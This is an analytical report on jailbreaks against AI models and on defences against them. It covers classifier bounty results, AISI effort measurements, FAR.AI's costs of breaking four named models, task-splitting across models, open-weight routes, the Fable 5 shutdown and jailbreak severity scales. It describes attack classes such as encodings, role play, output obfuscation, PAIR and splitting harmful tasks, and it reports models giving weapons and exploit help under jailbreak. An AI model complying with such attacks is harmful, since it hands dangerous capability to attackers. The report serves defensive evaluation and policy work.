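Some of the 10,000 prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but they were fixed, whereas participants in a public challenge could adapt their attacks to this particular system. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The most successful methods included encodings and role play, two classes of attack already familiar in 2023, which the classifiers had made much harder to use but had not eliminated.

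Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but could have updated them on a live service.

### What the successor changed

Further testing exposed two classes of attack that the first classifiers handled badly, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request among harmless material, and output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. Both exploit the fact that one classifier examines only the prompt and another examines only the answer.

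Attackers who use these methods get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two such attacks affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%. If classifiers push attackers towards methods like these, each successful attack probably does less harm, which would make the displacement benign. However, Cunningham and colleagues see the gap between the two attacks as a warning that others may preserve more of the model's ability.

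The successor uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. This change made attacks harder but raised the classifiers' computing cost by half. Anthropic therefore added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

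final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In tests on earlier jailbreak attempts, a combination of this kind beat either component alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested through bounty programmes. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Computing cost is relative to that of the first system.

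| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

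The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are so small that chance could account for much of the difference. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 such jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed during testing.

The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic says that the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in wrong refusals, but that compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The final system refused just under a third less traffic than the first system in the table, but more than either intermediate system.

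Participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions for the first system, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final system in about 1,700 combined hours. They also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

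### Measuring robustness in hours

If determined experts can eventually break every system, defences should be judged by how much effort that takes. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute measured this effort for the two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The newer system required a new jailbreak and over 7 hours of expert work, roughly 40 times as long.

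Davies (2025) welcomed the increase in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, but called time a "pretty rough metric". Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the tests covered only biology, a heavily defended subject. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. Its testers can also have advantages that outsiders lack. In one project with OpenAI, they had unreleased prototypes and could read the reasoning of the company's safety monitors. Times recorded with such access would understate an outsider's effort.

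The two tests measured whether the models complied, which doesn't establish that a novice could have used the answers to cause harm. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Davies says his team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects sufficiently dedicated attackers to keep doing the same.

The 7 hours, unlike the 10 minutes, included discovering the jailbreak, and attackers can share that work. If discovery takes D hours, each use takes u hours and n people share the result, the average time per attacker is

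D / n + u.

Suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find (D) and each attacker needs 10 minutes to use it (u). A lone attacker spends 7 hours and 10 minutes, but 42 attackers who share the jailbreak spend an average of 20 minutes each. The protection provided by the 7 hours therefore depends on how soon the developer can block a shared jailbreak.

### Patching from a few examples

Rapid response means fixing a defence soon after seeing a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, including Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking. For each strategy, they had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations covering a range of harmful requests. They then compared five ways of using this material to improve a defence.

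The best method trained an input filter on the imitations along with harmless prompts. New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, averaged over three models. Peng and colleagues also tried variants missing from the training data, such as a known strategy with an added encoding, and these succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

Stopping unseen variants is a diffusion of benefits, and its extent depends on the method. Filters that looked for fixed text patterns did well against the original strategies but considerably worse against the variants. Even the best filter had an example of every strategy in the test, so the test did not measure whether a patch for one strategy helps against an unrelated one. The attackers also could not study the patched filter and design a new variant against it. The benefit therefore probably extends through much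 of an attack class, but this test provides no evidence that it extends to other classes.

The best filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts after the patch. Peng and colleagues suspect the increase was small partly because the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

A developer can patch only the attacks it knows about. Anthropic has therefore followed its first bounty programmes with another, and it accepts reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people find on public forums. OpenAI keeps past jailbreaks for later tests and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), used them to check GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. These measures shorten the time that a publicly circulating jailbreak keeps working, but they do much less against someone who keeps a jailbreak secret or gets all the help they need in one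 sitting.

### Guarded subjects and their neighbours

Most of this progress covers a narrow range of requests. Davies describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varies between developers, with some recent models taking 30 minutes to jailbreak and others 5 hours. Even within a single category of misuse, the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

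Strong classifiers don't cover every subject, partly because developers build some safeguards to detect only one category. Some categories also have few legitimate uses, so developers can block them without turning away many innocent users. Computer security is harder because defenders and attackers often need the same information. Extending strong classifiers to every subject would therefore take more work and cause more wrong refusals.

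Strong protection for biology has evidently not spread to other subjects by itself. Someone who wants to do harm, but has no particular kind in mind, can still get past the safeguards on another subject in about 10 minutes. The figures do not show that protecting biology made other subjects easier to attack, since that would require times for the same model before the developer added the protection.

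Greater capability alone has not made models much more resistant to attack. The Institute compared models' capability, measured by their GPQA scores, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of request, so this is only indirect evidence about safeguards for biology, but it fits Davies's view that the large gains have come from developers' deliberate investment.

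Developers have since invested in protection against cyber misuse. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the Institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

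For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probe does. It also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. These results suggest a developer can strengthen its defences in a second subject by working on that subject directly. They do not measure how many hours a determined attacker would need to break Astra.

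OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so someone flagged for asking about one danger might get less help with others. OpenAI's overview gives no figures for this effect, which ends if the user switches to another company's model.

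## Attackers who switch to another model

A user refused by one company's model can turn to another's, so the effect of a strong safeguard depends on how well other companies defend their models and how much those models can help an attacker. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most detailed comparison of companies' defences.

### The price of breaking four models

In the summer of 2026 Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from the 67 building blocks, and an experienced red teamer composed the other 500. The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

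The test found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 249 for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT. On Grok, 385 of the red teamer's 500 jailbreaks were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. Many of the 448 share building blocks, so they exploit a smaller number of weaknesses. The red teamer's jailbreaks and the random ones worked best against the same models and on the same subjects. The red teamer's expertise seems to have made attacks on existing weak points more reliable without uncovering new ones.

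Dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one, and near-copies of a jailbreak add little to the chance of finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries candidates in random order, testing each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about 100 and stops once one proves reliable. The cost is roughly

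price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

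"Over $14,200" means the search found nothing. If a universal jailbreak exists, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much. All these figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. The full results do not support this, because the $58 is an average for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one subject, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

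The biology result is less certain than it looks. An automatic grader decided which answers counted as successes, and a comparison with human judgements showed that it missed a third of the real ones in biology. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses were probably uneven, since the grader also missed 27% of successes on explosives, yet some explosives jailbreaks still passed. Even so, Grok and Gemini may have universal biology jailbreaks that the test did not count.

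There is separate evidence that companies guard biology more closely. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer. Google's and xAI's services blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage.

### The cheapest route at these prices

Take the earlier model of 100 attackers with budgets from $0 to $1,000. Suppose they all want help with a chemical weapon and can use only these four AI models. Grok is the cheapest route at $102, so the number who attack is

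100 × (1 − 102 / 1,000) ≈ 90.

If Claude and GPT also cost $102 to break, 90 of the 100 would still attack, so their stronger safeguards don't stop anyone. If xAI raised the cost of breaking Grok above $14,200, attackers would turn to Gemini at $307, and 69 would attack. The number would fall to zero only after Google did the same. With the average costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, 94 would attack at first and 72 after xAI's improvement. For biology, according to the leaderboard's figures, none of the 100 could afford to attack.

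This is the reasoning behind FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which applies to every leading developer. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks should reliably get usable help in the five subjects. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors have already described and deployed, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection. The standard is voluntary, though, and the calculation above shows that a single company that declines to adopt it can leave the cheapest route open to attackers.

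*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why fixes also spread slowly between companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some jailbreaks but make participants sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether these agreements let participants warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

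The number of attackers also doesn't measure how much a model helps them. Suppose all 90 would have used Claude if it had been as easy to break as Grok, and that an attack with Grok's help does 60% as much harm as one with Claude's. Claude's safeguards reduce total harm from 90 units to 54, even though just as many people attack. The benefit of guarding a model therefore depends on how much more it could help an attacker than the best poorly guarded alternative.

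The difference in capability between models may be small. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, compared the latest flagship models in July. Their average scores on capability tests were mostly between 38% and 53%, while their scores on F5's security index ranged from about 16 to 93. General capability tests are only a rough guide, though, because two models with similar averages can differ greatly in the skills a particular attack requires.

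Switching may also be riskier than the prices suggest. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race in which attackers try one model after another until they give up, get caught or find one that helps. If each of four companies independently had a 10% chance of detecting an attacker, someone who tried all four would face a

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

chance of detection by at least one. Detection matters only if it has consequences elsewhere. A ban from one service leaves the others open, whereas a report to the police might not.

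### What adaptive and later tests add

The leaderboard found no jailbreaks for Claude or GPT, but the jailbreaks it covered did not adapt to the model's responses, so an attacker who does adapt might succeed. Less than a week after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They did not say who had found it or how much effort it took. The leaderboard's comparison of the four models may still be right, but the $14,200 price of breaking GPT may not hold for every method.

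Other tests suggest the gap between companies is larger under adaptive attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scores earlier models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist jailbreaks. Against fixed jailbreaks, Claude-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored at least 94. It also tested them with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the jailbreak based on the tested model's answers. Against PAIR, Claude-4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20.

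The network company Cisco found a similarly wide range across 15 models, with attacks over several messages succeeding between about 8% and 88% of the time. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often with reasoning switched on than with it off. Some attackers may therefore only need to change a setting, rather than switch to another company's model.

The weakest model may not stay the weakest for more than a few months. F5 (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.5 had entered its ranking at the bottom. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High third, with a security score of 93, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5's scores for the same model also change between editions, so small differences mean little. A rise from last place to third is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation, although it reflects only the attacks that F5 uses.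 If xAI's defences have improved that much in general, they will have done more to close attackers' easiest route than another improvement to Claude could have.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks covering 17 tests. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, and open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

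### Routes that avoid the guarded service

Even if every company improved the defences on its service, attackers could still use open-weight models and remove the safeguards themselves. Developers can't withdraw or update copies that people have already downloaded.

A good score on a jailbreak test is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need a jailbreak. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 on *aiXamine*'s test, higher than any of the proprietary models, but this shows only that it resists jailbreak prompts well.

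Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to generate many of the harmful requests in their tests. They then used its answers to all the requests to build the marking schemes for the four proprietary models. This shows that it was possible to get detailed answers without jailbreaking any of those four models. Nobody checked whether the information in the answers was correct, so this doesn't prove that they would help someone build a weapon.

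In the cheapest-route model, other companies cannot raise the cost of using an open-weight model. If renting computers and removing the model's refusals cost $200 in total, 80 of the 100 attackers would go ahead however well the four companies defended their services. The $200 figure is only illustrative, and the real cost depends on the size of the model and the attacker's skill. One person can also alter the model and share it with many others.

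Attackers can also use fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own examples. This can weaken refusals, because the model learned to refuse through training. The company has more control here than the developer of an open-weight model, since it can inspect the customer's examples, test the resulting model and keep its filters running on every conversation.

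An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Kumari mentions breaking a request into smaller steps as a way to get round a single model's refusal. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied a version that uses two models. A capable, well-guarded model does the difficult parts that look innocent, while a weaker model without effective safeguards does the easy parts that are plainly harmful. The researchers found that such combinations produced harmful results, including hacking scripts and code with deliberate security flaws, much more often than either model alone.

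A model that refuses every harmful request may still be unsafe if an attacker can split a task between it and another model. The guarded model might do the hardest part of the work without ever giving a forbidden answer. Its developer could look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, but would not see the part done with the other model. Refusing all the harmless-looking parts would also mean refusing many people with legitimate reasons to ask.

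Splitting helps most when the difficult steps have ordinary uses, as they often do in programming, and less when the difficult step is recognisably dangerous on its own. FAR.AI's leaderboard largely leaves splitting out. For half of its requests, Timm and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an attacker could not easily make look innocent, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain. Their expert reviewers disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures can overlap with industrial or educational ones. Splitting may also work relatively well in those subjects.

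### How much time strong safeguards buy

Supporters of strong safeguards can accept that weaker models will eventually catch up, because the delay still provides time to prepare, called an adaptation buffer. Software companies, for example, can use the guarded models to find and repair flaws before attackers have models good enough to find them.

The buffer is roughly four to eight months long, based on the lag the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025. The gap had narrowed over the two years before that estimate, and F5 reported in August 2026 that it was narrowing further, although differences in security persisted. In July, F5 Labs had singled out GLM-5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but only 47 on the security index. Test scores alone don't show how many months behind a model is, but these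 results give little reason to expect a buffer longer than the Institute's estimate.

How much a given delay limits an attacker depends on how fast AI is improving. The Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber task that models could complete on their own was doubling at least every eight months. If the doubling time is d months and open models trail by L months, they can complete tasks

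2^(−L/d)

times as long as the leading models can. With a doubling time of eight months and a lag of four to eight months, the result is between 0.71 and 0.5. When the leading model can do a two-hour task, the open one can do a task of 60 to 85 minutes. If the doubling time is only four months, the open model manages 30 to 60 minutes. A lag of the same length thus withholds more ability from attackers when progress is faster, but the next advance also arrives sooner.

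Open models may already have some dangerous abilities that first appeared in leading models. The Institute reports that models first wrote workable instructions for complex laboratory procedures in late 2024. If open models trailed by four to eight months in this skill too, they would have acquired it during 2025, though the lag in biology could differ from the general one. The Institute also found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used leading models instead of only the internet. A feasible plan is a long way from successful laboratory work. Still, guarding today's best models is more likely to delay access to their newest abilities than to withhold what models could already do in 2024.

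The buffer lasts only until the first comparable model with weak safeguards appears, whether that model is open or closed. An attacker doesn't have to wait eight months for an open-weight model if a competitor's service offers similar help today. The leaderboard suggests that the buffer can be very short for cyber and chemical requests. The argument for a buffer is stronger for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

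Whether a few months are enough depends on what needs to be prepared. A company can often fix a software flaw in days or weeks, although its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Building up vaccine production or disease surveillance takes years. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the safeguard only postpones the harm.

### What attackers are known to have chosen

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from testers. It shows that switching would work against certain models, but not how often people try another model after one refuses them. The companies' misuse reports describe real attackers, some of whom stayed with the model that had refused them. Google reported in January 2025 that attackers had tried public jailbreaks and reworded requests on Gemini without getting past its safeguards. In November of that year it described a hacker linked to China whom Gemini refused at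 first. The hacker stayed with Gemini but changed method, and obtained help by claiming to be taking part in a hacking competition.

Anthropic reported in the same month that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Real attackers therefore do split tasks, although this group did so to get more help from one guarded model.

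Some attackers have used several models or chosen an open one. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some of the groups it had banned were also using other companies' AI. Google described a Russian military intelligence group using malware that gets its commands from an open-weight Qwen model. In the 2026 break-in at a European telecommunications provider, the attacker used a jailbroken DeepSeek model. None of these cases establishes that the attackers chose a model because another had refused them. They may have chosen an open model because it is cheap, private or easy to build into their own tools.

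Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Boko Haram's training suggests that refusals hinder attackers enough to justify learning to bypass them, and that some attackers would rather jailbreak a guarded model than settle for an unguarded one.

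These reports are a poor basis for estimating how common each choice is. Someone who gave up after a refusal looks the same in a company's records as someone who moved to a model on a private computer, because the requests stop in both cases.

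## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown and the scoring of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 added little risk because it gave attackers only what they could already get from other models. The US government had treated the same jailbreak as a threat to national security, and its response took the model offline worldwide.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive computer security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests and answers, to keep that ability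 from the public.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved.

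Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic as saying that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known time the United States has used export controls in this way.

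On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, but users were without Fable 5 for 19, which probably explains why reports give both figures.

### How serious the bypass was

The officials' reasoning is harder to assess than Anthropic's, because Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said they did not consider other models national security threats. Fable 5 differed in having an unusually capable model behind its safeguards. Techzine repeats a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. An official who believed this had a reason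 to act before anyone had established how far the bypass reached.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached nothing of the kind. In its first statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *US Orders Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5* (2026), the company called the vulnerabilities few, minor and previously known. It later reported that many weaker models could find them too, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

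Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. The researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and in her view every AI model needs to help defenders by answering such questions.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that these results were of little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more on a harder target. Anthropic also doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, which matters because a model pointed to the flawed code has an easier task than one that must search a whole program.

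Other evidence suggests the bypass was limited. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, and FAR.AI's later test with fixed attacks found none. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports the Center's praise for the new safeguards, but relies on Anthropic's account. Anthropic had trained a new classifier by the time the government lifted the controls, so that decision doesn't show who was right about the original risk.

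That classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout the suspension and is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, neither the suspension nor the new classifier kept this help from anyone. The suspension could have reduced the risk only if it withheld more dangerous help that the bypass had not yet revealed.

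The order may have influenced companies it did not target. Techzine suggests that it frightened OpenAI into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. But a slower release does not by itself make a model harder to jailbreak.

### Harmless requests that the safeguards block

Fable 5 had done something its safeguards should have stopped, but the result was not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

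Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers are supposed to block both categories. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, mostly helps defenders, but Anthropic blocks a large share of it as part of the margin. It tries to allow benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates.

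Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of these categories. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. In the low-risk case, Anthropic thinks the public gains from letting Fable 5 find the flaw so that someone can fix it. Anthropic's view of what its own model should refuse therefore depends partly on what competitors' models can do.

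Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets no further than the safety margin, and it classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, between minor and universal ones.

### Can a developer block every jailbreak?

Wired reported in June 2026 that the White House had demanded that all jailbreaks be blocked. Anthropic believes complete protection is probably impossible. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published what he presents as a mathematical proof that it is impossible in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

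Vassilev starts from work by the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that certain systems of axioms, if they contain no contradiction, leave some statements that they can neither prove nor disprove. Adding axioms to settle those statements leaves others unsettled. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* gives the steps from there:

1. A model's guardrails are a finite set of rules.
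2. Such rules form the same kind of system as Gödel's axioms, so they too have gaps.
3. Language offers unlimited ways to hide a harmful purpose, so a finite set of rules cannot settle every case.
4. For any finite set of guardrails, therefore, some prompt gets the model to disregard them.

If the developer adds a rule against that prompt, the enlarged set is still finite and the argument applies again.

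The second step needs the most support. Gödel's result applies only to consistent systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list, not to every finite list of rules. A model that refuses every request follows a single rule, and no prompt gets harmful help from it. The conclusion therefore also requires the premise that the model keeps answering a wide range of requests, as any useful product must.

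Real services also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so developers have good practical reason to expect that some prompts will get past their defences, whether or not the comparison with Gödel holds.

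The existence of such a prompt does not determine what it costs to find. Suppose an attacker tries prompts at random, each attempt costs c dollars, and a share p of the prompts work. The expected cost of finding one is

c / p.

At 10 cents an attempt, finding a working prompt by random search costs $100 on average if one prompt in a thousand works and $100,000 if one in a million does. In the earlier example of 100 attackers with budgets of up to $1,000, 90 would go ahead in the first case and none in the second. Vassilev's conclusion is true in both cases. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and usually do better than a random search, but only testing can show how much better.

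Vassilev does not conclude that guardrails are useless. The proof does not show attackers how to find the prompt, and he wants developers to make the search take more resources than attackers have. He recommends testing constantly, updating after each discovery, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Help Net Security also reports that fine-tuning attacks got past Claude Haiku's guardrails in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%. These figures have little bearing on Vassilev's argument, which is about prompts, because fine-tuning changes the model itself.

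### Two scales for severity

If some jailbreaks will always remain, developers need to decide which to fix first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both cover jailbreaks for cyberattacks and use nearly the same four components.

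| | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Overall rating | Sum of the scores, converted to a level from 0 to 4 | Sum of four scores from 0 to 3, converted to a rating from low to critical |
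| Status | Early draft | Version 1.0, with comments due by 21 December 2026 |

Anthropic distinguishes skill in computer attacks from skill with language models. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help an expert in computer attacks or only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could give experts valuable help and still be very hard to use.

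The levels on Anthropic's scale are roughly exponential, so each is several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's examples. Anthropic gives a 4, the critical level, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack, and a 0 to a demonstration of a well-known database attack copied from common tutorials.

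Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. The rule lets them account for dangers the formula misses, but stops a developer from persuading them to lower a high score.

In both systems, capability gain can override the other scores. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores zero for gain is rated 0 overall without further scoring. Tom's Hardware describes gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores in the Forum's framework. The Forum says a jailbreak with zero gain may still be harmful, and that companies should handle it under their usual policies and security ratings. It also advises against relying on the framework while it is open for comment.

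### The same jailbreak, scored twice

Capability gain compares what an attacker can do with the jailbreak to what the same attacker could do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak rates 0.

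A competitor's release can have the same effect. Suppose a jailbreak gets a guarded model to find software flaws and write malware as well as it would without safeguards. A novice can use the jailbreak, but discovering it takes expensive computing equipment. The jailbreak might score as follows on the Forum's scale before and after a competitor releases an equally capable model that does both tasks without a jailbreak.

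| Component | Before the rival's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 out of 12 | 6 out of 12, but the zero for gain keeps the rating at the bottom |

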